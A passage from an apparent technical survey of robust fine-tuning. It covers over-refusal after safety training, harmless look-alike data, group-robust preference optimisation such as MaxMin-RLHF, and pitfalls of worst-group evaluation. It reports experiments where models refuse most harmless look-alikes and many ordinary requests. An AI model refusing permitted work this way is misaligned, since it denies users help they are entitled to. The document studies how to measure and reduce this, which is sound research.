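Training on harmful requests alone pushes $r$ towards 1. At $r = 0.99$, the loss is 0.01 on harmful requests and 4.6 on look-alikes. Training on an equal mixture brings $r$ to 0.5, where the loss is 0.69 on both. Both losses can fall below 0.69 only if the model learns to tell the two kinds of request apart. Training on harmful requests alone does not push the model to learn this, because refusing everything already brings their loss close to zero.

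The result is over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Much of a harmful request is usually harmless. A request for help with a fake customer testimonial, for example, can include a request for help making a video. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested whether models learn to refuse the harmless parts too. They used GPT-4o to remove only the harmful intent from each training request. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses anything, declined 3.6% of these harmless rewrites before training. After training only on refusals, it declined all of them. It still declined 96.4% when GPT-4o had reworded them to be much less like the originals.

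*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that this spillover begins early in fine-tuning, so simply stopping sooner is unlikely to prevent it.

### Training on the hardest harmful requests

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) compared training on harmful requests alone with training on a mixture. They started with 5,000 harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training, and sampled 64 answers to each from the model they wanted to improve. Three classifiers decided by majority vote whether each answer was harmful, and a request's difficulty was the share of its answers judged harmful.

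They kept only requests that produced both harmful and safe answers, which left 2,388 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 2,488 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then fine-tuned each model on one of its own safe answers to each request. For the 8B model, the "hardest half" includes every request for which more than about 9% of the answers were harmful, so it includes some requests that the model usually answered safely.

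Other runs used a random half of the same requests, or added one harmless look-alike for every harmful request. A control run used only ordinary harmless requests. In the table, the "harmful" column gives the share of harmful requests that led to a harmful answer, and the other columns give the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Training data | 8B: harmful | 8B: look-alikes refused | 8B: ordinary refused | 3B: harmful | 3B: look-alikes refused | 3B: ordinary refused |
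|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary requests only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

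Training on the hardest half alone nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the models then refused most look-alikes and a third to a half of ordinary requests. The control run rules out fine-tuning in general as the main cause of these refusals. Adding look-alikes to the training data prevented many of the refusals but reduced safety by a few points. The mixed runs were twice as long and kept the same harmful examples in the same order, so the look-alikes did not replace any of them.

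Before training, the 3B model gave a safe answer to 79.9% of the harmful requests and answered 85.7% of the look-alikes, so harmful requests were the worst group. After training on the hardest half, it answered only 10.0% of the look-alikes, which became the worst group. Worst-group accuracy fell for both models in all four safety runs, but it is a poor way to judge these runs because it counts a needless refusal as just as bad as a harmful answer.

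When the mixture included look-alikes, training on the hardest half of the harmful examples led to fewer harmful answers but more needless refusals than training on a random half. Both models showed the same ordering on a second pair of test sets. On the second safety test, the 8B model trained on the random half and look-alikes gave harmful answers 4.4% of the time, up from 3.2% before training.

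The choice between the two mixtures therefore depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with a needless refusal. On the 8B model, the hardest half led to 2.8 fewer harmful answers per 100 harmful requests and 19 more refusals per 100 look-alikes. If both kinds of request are equally common, the hardest half is the better choice only if a harmful answer is at least seven times as bad as a needless refusal. For the 3B model, the threshold is about four. If look-alikes are ten times as common as harmful requests, the thresholds are ten times as high.

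Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half, which includes milder requests, teaches a finer distinction. The hardest half may also make the model more cautious about everything. A test would be to add more look-alikes to the hardest half until models trained on either mixture give the same number of harmful answers, and then compare their refusals. The experiment used only the one-for-one ratio, with one run per setting, on two small Llama models.

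### Which harmless examples to add

Adding ordinary requests to the training data does little to reduce over-refusal because they don't look harmful. Xue and colleagues compared adding about 22,000 general instruction examples with adding 248 harmless examples made from the harmful training requests. With the general examples, the uncensored Llama 3 refused 99.9% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful and 95.8% of school maths problems. With the 248 matched examples, it refused 59.2% of the harmful-looking requests and 1.0% of the maths problems.

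On one safety test, however, the model complied with 8.0% of harmful requests after training with the matched examples, compared with 1.4% after training with the general examples and 85.7% before any safety training. Similarly, an uncensored Qwen2.5 model's refusals of the look-alikes fell from 99.6% to 51.6%, while its harmful compliance rose from 0.5% to 4.9%. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss refusals worded differently.

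Matched examples alone may not be enough. Gupta and colleagues' mixtures contained no ordinary requests, and both models still refused such requests about three times as often as before training. Adding some ordinary requests to the mixture seems sensible, though neither study tested it.

### When users want different things

Harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them contain clues to the right response, but when two groups of users disagree about the same question, the prompt may contain none.

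Developers usually teach a model what people like through preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, trains on these pairs directly. Let $y_w$ be the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss is

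$$\ell = -\ln \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The quantity $h$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer, and $\beta$ sets how strongly each such move lowers the loss. At the start $h = 0$ and the loss is 0.69. If the model makes the preferred answer twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely, then $h = \ln 4$, and with $\beta = 1$ the loss is 0.22.

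If 80 per cent of users prefer answer A and 20 per cent prefer answer B, ordinary DPO moves the model towards A until $\sigma(\beta h) = 0.8$, which gives a loss of 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. Minimising the larger loss leads to $\sigma(\beta h) = 0.5$ and a loss of 0.69 for both groups. Training started at this value, so the worst-group objective has taught the model nothing about this question. Training on the minority alone would move the model towards B and give the majority the higher loss. But if the prompt identifies the user's group, the model can learn to give A to one group and B to the other, and both losses can approach zero.

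### Group Robust Preference Optimization

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combines both ideas by putting the group's name in the prompt and minimising the largest of the groups' DPO losses. The training procedure is close to group DRO, but it draws comparisons from the pooled data and divides each one's effect by its group's share of the data, so that large groups don't dominate merely because they appear more often. The paper abbreviates its method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm of that name.

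In artificial tests with 300 comparisons and two groups, the method generally had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary preference tuning. When the groups differed only in size, weighting them by size did nearly as well. Adaptive weights helped more when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. In some of these tests, a variant of the method overfitted and chose worse actions than ordinary tuning, even though its worst-group loss was lower.

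Ramesh and colleagues tested a language model, Gemma-2B, on survey questions about politics, religion, technology and other topics, with answers from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt named the country. The preferred answer was the most popular one in that country, and the rejected answer was a random alternative. They fine-tuned the model with IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed value of $h$ instead of always pushing it higher.

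Averaged over five runs, the robust version had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary IPO. It gave more weight to the second and fifth groups, which had done worst before preference tuning. If the numbering follows the order above, these are Egypt and Japan, so neither was a small group. The size of the gain is hard to judge because the paper shows it only in graphs and the test used a tenth of the data, about 31 questions for China and 71 for Japan. Using the most popular answer as the target also hides disagreement within each country.

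### MaxMin-RLHF and later methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older form of preference tuning, first trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to write answers with high predicted reward. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested a single reward model on two groups of users who disagreed. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted their choices with 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy was 71.6% for that group and 42.0% for the minority. The minority result was worse than chance because the model had learned the majority's opposite preference.

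Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a separate reward model for each group. It doesn't need to know who belongs to which group:

1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the users assigned to it, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments settle.
4. Train the language model, at each step raising the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

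GPT-4 simulated the users. The method sorted all 60 training users correctly after four rounds. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the tuned model's answer over the answer from the starting model, Tulu2-7B. Each of the three tests used a different pair of groups, A and B, and A was the larger group when their sizes differed.

| Training | Test 1: A, B | Test 2: A, B | Test 3: A, B |
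|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| One reward model, ten A users per B user | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF did 10 to 15 points better for group B than a single reward model trained on unequal groups. But MaxMin-RLHF appears to have used equal numbers of users from both groups, so the middle row is a fairer comparison. Compared with that row, it did 8, 2 and 3 points better for group B. With only 50 test prompts, these differences could be due to chance.

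The method also has to compare rewards between groups, which is difficult because a reward model predicts choices from the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding 5 to every reward for one group leaves the reward model's predictions unchanged, but can change which group appears to be worst off. Developers therefore need a common reference point, such as each group's average reward for the starting model's answers.

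*MPO* (2025) notes that training several reward models is expensive and that balancing their competing goals can make training unstable. Other successors change the algorithm itself. For example, *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) modifies the reinforcement learning version of GRPO for users with different preferences.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, change the goal to keeping each group's satisfaction close to the highest it could get from any fixed way of choosing answers. They divide that highest satisfaction by the group's actual satisfaction, so a ratio of 1 means the two are equal and a higher ratio is worse. Their method uses information about a user's groups to choose the answer.

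They tested it on the ratings that 3,369 people gave to four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and expertise. The ratio for the worst group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with a method that treated everyone the same, which correspond to roughly 93% and 78% of the group's best. Picking a coffee at random gave 1.12, which was better for the worst group than optimising for the whole population. In a second test, a language model rated six fixed answers to one question, and the ratios were 1.07 with their method and 1.36 with the other. Neither test involved fine-tuning a language model.

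### Should the worst-off group decide?

Chakraborty and colleagues take their objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which maximises the welfare of the worst-off. Three good reasons support applying this rule to language models. A group's share of the training data may depend more on how easy its members were to recruit than on how much they need the model. Averaging also allows a small gain for many people to outweigh a large loss for a few. Finally, a model that serves its worst-off group acceptably will remain acceptable on average if the mix of users changes.

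One objection is that the rule can make others worse off without helping anyone. Suppose one model satisfies 60 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B, and another satisfies 60 and 95 per cent. The rule ranks them equally, though the second is better. Giving the average any weight in the objective would rank the second model higher, and Ramesh and colleagues describe such a blend.

The rule is harder to defend when it picks a model that satisfies 61 and 62 per cent over one that satisfies 60 and 95, because B loses 33 points so that A can gain one. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) instead sets a minimum for every group and maximises the average among the options that meet it. With a minimum of 60 per cent, the model with 60 and 95 wins. In a simplified model of deciding whose preferences to collect, the paper proves that suitable group weights can produce this solution when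 groups don't overlap. Someone still has to choose the minimum, but that seems better than following a formula that can require such a large loss. The loss may be small in practice, though. In the three MaxMin-RLHF tests, group A scored at most about one point below its best result with a single reward model.

Another worry is that a small group may steer the model based on very little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF badly serves a minority that supplies few comparisons, because that group's reward model is then unreliable. They propose learning the features that matter to people from everyone's comparisons, and learning only the weights on those features separately for each group.

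On film reviews, with a minority of 1%, the minority's average score rose from 0.590 with MaxMin-RLHF to 0.687 with the shared features. Training with the true preferences gave 0.808. On maths explanations, sharing helped when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, but it lowered the score from 0.317 to 0.277 at 15% and from 0.296 to 0.270 at 20%. So the majority's data can help a small group even though the two groups disagree, but the benefit may disappear once the small group has enough data of its own.

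Noise needs a different remedy. If members of one group split 70 to 30 on a question, even a perfect model of their preferences has a DPO loss of 0.61. Using excess loss instead of raw loss accounts for this. Asking the same people some questions twice would show how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness.

*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a robust objective built on biased feedback can preserve or amplify undesirable preferences. A developer should therefore decide in advance which preferences to exclude, even if the group that holds them appears to be badly served.

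The last objection is that whoever defines the groups decides who is worst off. Suppose a model satisfies 60 per cent of users in one region and 65 per cent in another, but the second region consists of equal numbers of older users at 40 per cent and younger ones at 90. Training on the worst-off group would favour the first region if users were grouped by region alone, but the older users in the second if they were also grouped by age. No formula removes the need to choose the groups, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers state whose judgements define success, whether those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup.

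The choice is less drastic when groups can overlap, because a developer can name both regions and age bands. Brodkey and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers every named group at once. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it also grows in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share, so halving that share roughly doubles the total. People whose needs fit none of the named groups still have no protection.

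### What to keep in the mixture and what to measure

For refusals, the mixture should pair harmful requests with harmless ones that share their topic and wording. A language model can write the harmless versions, as in the experiment by Xue and colleagues, but someone should check that they are harmless. The mixture should also include some ordinary requests. If the model still refuses too many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the developer can replace some of the hardest harmful requests with milder ones.

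The preference mixture should keep comparisons from every group, including comparisons on which the groups agree, because the model learns from these what everyone wants from an answer. Where groups disagree, each prompt needs to identify the group, and that information must also be available when people use the model. If it isn't, the developer has to choose a compromise or let the model ask users what they want.

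The developer should measure harmful compliance and needless refusals on the same version of the model. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tried three ways of reducing refusals in four Llama models without changing their weights. All three raised compliance with both safe and unsafe requests, though compliance with unsafe requests rose only moderately in the newest model. A drop in refusals alone may therefore just mean that the model has become less careful. Matched pairs avoid this problem if a pair counts as correct only when the model refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one, because models that refuse everything and models that refuse nothing then both score zero.

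For preferences, each group's result is easiest to interpret when compared with the result of a model tuned for that group alone. Repeating the questions with a different group named in the prompt also helps. The model is not using the group name if its answers never change, and it is relying on stereotypes if they change on questions where the groups agree.

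## How to tell whether the worst condition really improved

Developers usually judge robust fine-tuning by the worst-group gain, which is the lowest group score after training minus the lowest before. This number can understate how much the originally worst group improved, because a different group may be lowest after training. It can also overstate the improvement, because people tend to report the best of many runs.

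### When another group becomes the worst

Suppose accuracy in three conditions changes like this:

| | Condition A | Condition B | Condition C | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 64% | 80% | 60% | 68% |
| After training | 72% | 63% | 79% | 63% | 71.3% |

Condition A, which the developer set out to fix, gained 12 points, and the average rose by 3.3. The worst-group score rose by only 3 points because B, which got slightly worse, is now the weakest condition. A reader who saw only the worst-group gain would think the training had barely worked, while one who saw only the gain on A would miss what happened to B.

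The worst-group gain can never be larger than the gain of the group that started out worst. Write $s_g$ and $s'_g$ for the scores of group $g$ before and after training, and let A be the group with the lowest score before. Then

$$\min_g s'_g - \min_g s_g \;=\; \min_g s'_g - s_A \;\le\; s'_A - s_A$$

The two gains are equal only if A still has the lowest score after training.

Noise can also hide part of a gain. Suppose one of four conditions has a true accuracy of 60 per cent, the other three have 75, and training lifts the first to 75. If each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, the lowest score after training will average about 73 per cent, because the lowest of four equally good conditions is usually one that scored below its true accuracy by chance. Before training, the weak condition is so far behind that it almost always has the lowest score, so noise barely changes the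 average of the lowest score. The measured gain is therefore about 13 points on average, though the true gain is 15. This underestimate grows as training brings the conditions closer to equal accuracy.

In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) found a moving minimum in real data. They studied prompt optimisation, in which a program searches for a better instruction without changing the model's weights. But researchers also judge fine-tuned models by the minimum. One task was to detect toxic comments in six languages. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's balanced accuracy on this task, which is the average of its accuracy on toxic comments and its accuracy on harmless ones.

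| Prompt | English | German | Russian | Arabic | Hindi | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.1% | 77.7% | 97.2% | 79.9% | 81.9% | 72.1% |
| Optimised | 93.9% | 74.5% | 96.0% | 79.1% | 85.7% | 78.2% |

The first optimised prompt raised the Amharic score by a statistically significant 6.1 points. German then replaced Amharic as the worst language, so the lowest score across languages rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. A second optimised prompt raised Amharic less (5.5 points) but raised the lowest score more (3.4 points). Which prompt is better depends on whether the aim is to help Amharic speakers or to raise the lowest score.

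The optimised prompt improved the model's judgement in Amharic rather than just making it call more comments toxic. The share of toxic Amharic comments the model caught rose from 60% to 85%, but its accuracy on harmless ones fell from 84% to 71%. To check whether greater strictness alone explained the gain, Marchenko and Somov wrote eleven versions of the original prompt that changed only how strict the model should be. The best of these had almost the same rate of false alarms as the optimised prompt but caught only 76% of the toxic comments.

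### How large a gain chance alone can produce

Measured gains contain noise, and the largest of many noisy gains is usually positive even if nothing has improved. Suppose each measured gain has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent. If every candidate is really only as good as the starting model, the best of three will appear to gain about 1.7 points on average, and the best of 20 about 3.7. A developer who tries 20 settings for one training method and three for another therefore gives the first method an average advantage of about 2 points from noise alone.

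Marchenko and Somov call the average best gain under these circumstances the chance baseline. Real candidates make many of the same mistakes, so their errors are not independent, and it is better to estimate the baseline from the saved predictions:

1. Score the starting model and all $N$ candidates on the same test questions, and compute each candidate's worst-group gain.
2. Make an artificial test set by drawing questions at random from the real one, with replacement. Keep the number of questions in each combination of group and label the same, and use the same draw for every candidate.
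3. Compute each candidate's worst-group gain on the artificial set, and subtract the gain it had on the real one. The remainder is an estimate of noise.
4. Record the largest of the $N$ remainders.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The average of the recorded values is the chance baseline.

Suppose two candidates gained 2 and 1 points on the real test and 5 and 0 on an artificial one. Subtracting the real gains from the artificial ones leaves 3 and −1, and the larger of these, 3, is recorded. The recorded values also give a p-value, which is the share of them at least as large as the best gain on the real test.

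The table gives the results for the paper's three tasks, in percentage points. The groups were eight identities that the comments mention for CivilComments, and ten genres of text for MultiNLI, where the model only had to spot contradictions.

| Task | Prompts compared | Best worst-group gain | Chance baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.74 |
| MultiNLI | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 0.014 |
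| Toxicity in six languages | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.13 |

On CivilComments, the worst-group gain from the best of 36 prompts was smaller than the average gain expected from chance alone. Only the MultiNLI gain was clearly larger than chance. The multilingual gain was within the range of chance even though Amharic really had improved, so a weak group may have improved even when the worst-group gain is no larger than chance could produce.

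The chance baseline was high on CivilComments partly because it was unclear which group was worst. For a typical prompt, the group with the lowest score on the real test also had the lowest score on only 47% of the artificial tests, compared with 91% for MultiNLI and 93% for the six languages. When different prompts have different lowest-scoring groups, their errors have less in common, and the largest error tends to be larger.

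This procedure accounts for luck in the choice of test questions. A fine-tuned model's score also depends on luck in training, such as the order of the examples, and measuring that effect requires repeated training runs.

### Dividing the same test into more groups

Dividing a test into smaller groups can also hide real gains, because each group's score is less certain. Marchenko and Somov demonstrated this on MultiNLI by dividing the same questions and model answers into random groups. With the whole test as one group, 17 of 22 optimised prompts had a significant gain. With ten random groups, the confidence intervals were about three times as wide, and typically none of the prompts had a significant gain.

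With the ten real genres, two prompts had significant gains. The same genre was the worst for every prompt, so the comparison was always about the same group, which is why random groups are a useful control. If a comparison shows no gain with either real or random groups but shows one on the whole test, the test is probably too small for that many groups.

Groups defined by both an attribute and the correct label help to expose shortcuts, but a model can raise its lowest score on them simply by changing how often it gives each answer. One prompt raised accuracy on harmless comments mentioning black people by 22 points but lowered accuracy on toxic ones from 82.4% to 60.8%. Balanced accuracy across the two barely changed, from 67.7% to 67.9%. Any report that uses such groups should therefore also give the balanced accuracy for each attribute.

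### Gains that disappeared on other models

Four optimised prompts significantly improved results on the group that was worst at the start, two on Amharic and two on the worst MultiNLI genre. Marchenko and Somov then ran the same prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, which were about as accurate as Gemma with the original prompts and mostly did poorly on the same groups. None of the four gains held on either model. In three of the eight tests, the optimised prompt did significantly worse than the original.

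If the gains on Gemma had been pure luck, they should have shrunk towards zero on the other models. The significant losses there suggest instead that the optimisers had fitted the prompts to Gemma's particular mistakes. Four prompts are a small sample, however, and fine-tuned weights can't be moved to a different model the way a prompt can. The nearest equivalent is to fine-tune a second model on the same mixture. Mixtures may well carry over better than prompts, since the ones Siboni and Rostami chose with a large Qwen3 model also worked on smaller models, but those models were all from the same family.

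Marchenko and Somov recommend seven checks for a worst-group gain. The first six need only saved predictions:

1. Test whether the overall score improved before dividing the questions into groups.
2. Repeat the comparison with random groups.
3. Report the number of candidates and the chance baseline next to the best gain.
4. Report how often the same group stays worst when the test questions are redrawn.
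5. Report the number of groups and the width of the confidence intervals.
6. Report the gain on the group that was worst at the start.
7. Test whether the gain holds on another model.

The last check cost them less than $2.50 per task. For fine-tuning it is far more expensive, because it means another training run.

### Choosing checkpoints and settings

Developers also use worst-group scores during training to choose a checkpoint, learning rate, or group weights. This can backfire when the validation set is small, even if the aim is to improve the worst group.

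In *Shaky Prepend*, Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) compared choosing settings by worst-group loss with choosing them by overall loss, using simulated prediction problems designed so that the two measures favored different settings. With 26,000 training points, choosing by worst-group loss did lower that loss. With 260, it became unreliable, and for one algorithm it led to a higher worst-group loss than choosing by overall loss did. They recommend choosing by the target measure when there is enough validation data and by overall loss when there is not. The simulations used simple functions of one variable, so the exact sizes of these effects can't be applied to language models, but the problem is general because choosing by a noisy score favors settings that scored well by luck.

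Averaging the few worst groups is a compromise. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Stylized Meta-Album* on images they had redrawn in different artistic and natural styles, with eight kinds of object in eight styles making 64 groups. The table shows the accuracy on the worst group in the final test for each way of choosing the settings.

| Images | Chosen by overall accuracy | Chosen by the worst group | Chosen by the average of the three worst |
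|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 19.8% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Birds | 85.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Dogs | 31.2% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Plants | 64.3% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Aerial views | 56.9% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Textures | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

Choosing settings by their average accuracy on the three worst groups gave the best result on five of the six image sets, all but dogs, though only the leads on birds and plants were clearly larger than the noise. Choosing by the single worst group did worse than ignoring the groups on four of the six. One likely reason is that many settings had a worst-group accuracy near zero on the harder image sets, so there was little to distinguish them. With 16 groups instead of 64, the three-group average came first on only two of the six, so its advantage is doubtful for a developer with five prompt formats.

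Averaging also changes the criterion the developer uses to choose settings. Marchenko and Somov found that smoothed versions of the minimum gave more repeatable results, mostly because they ranked the prompts in almost the same order as the plain average. A developer can reasonably choose settings using the average of the worst few groups, but the final report still needs to include the lowest score.

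Choosing a method's settings by one measure and its checkpoint by another can also cause problems. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) chose the strength of each robust method by worst-group accuracy, but the checkpoint by average loss. One method, which emphasised individual examples with high loss and used no groups, reached 89.9% accuracy on average but only 18.5% on its worst group.

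The score used to choose a checkpoint is too optimistic to report, whatever the selection rule. Scoring the chosen checkpoint and the starting model again on fresh questions fixes this. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this approach on systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the best version. Some systems used 16 examples for each choice, and others used 64. Rescoring only the first and last instructions of the 16-example systems on 64 fresh examples estimated their gain more accurately than the 64-example systems' own scores estimated theirs. A worst-group score needs more fresh questions than that, because each group needs its own.

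### Better accuracy and better reliability

A more accurate model is not always better at indicating when it might be wrong. For tasks with a fixed list of answers, a system can return a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. Its coverage is the share of inputs for which the set contains the right label. To reach 90 per cent coverage, developers take some labelled examples and find the score threshold that includes the right label in the set for 90 per cent of them. Even if that threshold gives the intended coverage on average, coverage can be much lower for a small group.

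In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) compared robust training with setting a separate threshold for each group as ways to improve coverage for the worst group. They fine-tuned an image network on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. The table gives results for the worst group.

| Training | Accuracy | Coverage with one shared threshold | Coverage with a threshold per group |
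|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.6% | 56.8% | 86.5% |
| Group DRO | 73.8% | 73.3% | 86.1% |
| Fixed reweighting | 46.6% | 48.5% | 86.4% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 22 points and worst-group coverage under a shared threshold by 16.5 points. Giving each group its own threshold raised the ordinary model's worst-group coverage by almost 30 points without retraining, and coverage then no longer depended on how the model was trained. The coverage figures remain below the 90% target mainly because each is the lowest of four noisy group estimates.

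This result is partly true by construction, since each group's threshold is set to reach 90%. In a version of the experiment with a different image network, separate thresholds also increased the worst group's average set from 1.08 labels to 1.28. This is a drawback because there were only two possible labels, and a set containing both is always right but useless. The thresholds did not make any single answer more accurate, which still requires training. But if the goal is to pass uncertain cases to a person, a developer should try separate thresholds before retraining the model. They require knowing or predicting each input's group, which is easy for a prompt format but may be neither easy nor acceptable for a user's sex or ethnicity.

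### A fair test of hardest-only training

Most of the comparisons published so far set hardest-only training against one or two alternatives. That is too few to tell why it won or lost. Suppose there are five conditions and a budget of 10,000 examples. A fair test would include at least these runs:

| Run | Training data | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest-only | 10,000 from the worst condition | The method under test |
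| Uniform mixture | 2,000 from each condition | The usual alternative |
| Random subset | 10,000 drawn at random from all the data | Separates the effect of selection from the effect of training at all |
| Tilted mixture | 6,000 from the worst condition, 1,000 from each of the others | Shows whether a little other data helps |
| Adaptive reweighting | 10,000 draws, with weights that follow the losses | Allows for a change of worst condition |

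Comparing against a random subset matters most when "hardest" refers to individual examples. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) pairs every difficult subset with a random one of the same size, at six sizes from 1% to 75% of the data. *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning* (2025) also includes the examples with the lowest loss, which is an easy way to check whether difficulty has any effect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) selected 15,607 Greek training examples by reasoning quality, and later found that a random sample of the same size worked just as well.

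Every run should start from the same model and use the same number of steps, batch size and learning-rate schedule. Each method should also be tried with the same number of settings, and adaptive reweighting should be regularised, because it often fails otherwise. If the budgets differ, a run with more data usually also gets more updates. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) notes that, for this reason, its results are exactly comparable between methods at the same budget but not between budgets. The report should also give the number of training tokens, since hard examples are often longer.

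Repeating each run with several random seeds is the requirement that takes the most compute. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes that were smaller than this 7.7-point spread. Noisy data can make the problem worse. When *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama-2 with 40% of the labels flipped, the run with one seed was unharmed, another lost 11 points and a third collapsed. Training on a worst condition with many wrong labels could be similarly unstable.

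If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of seeds per method needed to detect a true difference $\Delta$ nine times out of ten is about

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With the 4.4-point deviation in the Greek experiment, detecting a 6.3-point difference takes about 11 seeds, and a 3.2-point difference takes about 40. Few developers can run that many. With a deviation of 1 point, however, six seeds are enough to detect a 2-point difference. It makes sense to run the uniform mixture three or four times first, measure the deviation of the worst condition's score, and then work out which differences the test can realistically detect. The worst condition's score may vary more than the average.

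The test itself can then follow these steps:

1. Identify the worst condition on one set of questions, and don't use those questions again.
2. Write down which result would count as a success, including the largest acceptable loss in the other conditions. Marchenko and Somov recorded 18 predictions before their later experiments, and nine of them failed outright.
3. Train all the runs, and choose every checkpoint by the same rule on validation data.
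4. Score the chosen checkpoints once on fresh questions, using the same questions in every condition if possible.
5. Include at least one condition that was in none of the training data, such as a new prompt format. Gündüz's Turkish speech recogniser looked better than the original until someone tested it on unfamiliar recordings.
6. For each method, report the score in every condition, the average, the lowest score and the gain in the condition that was worst at the start, with the spread between seeds.

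The comparison with the tilted mixture is the most informative, because hardest-only training can beat the uniform mixture and still lose to a better one. If hardest-only training also beats the tilted mixture, on both the lowest score and the unseen condition, the easier data was probably taking the place of more useful data. If it beats only the uniform mixture, the right response is to change the mixture's proportions.
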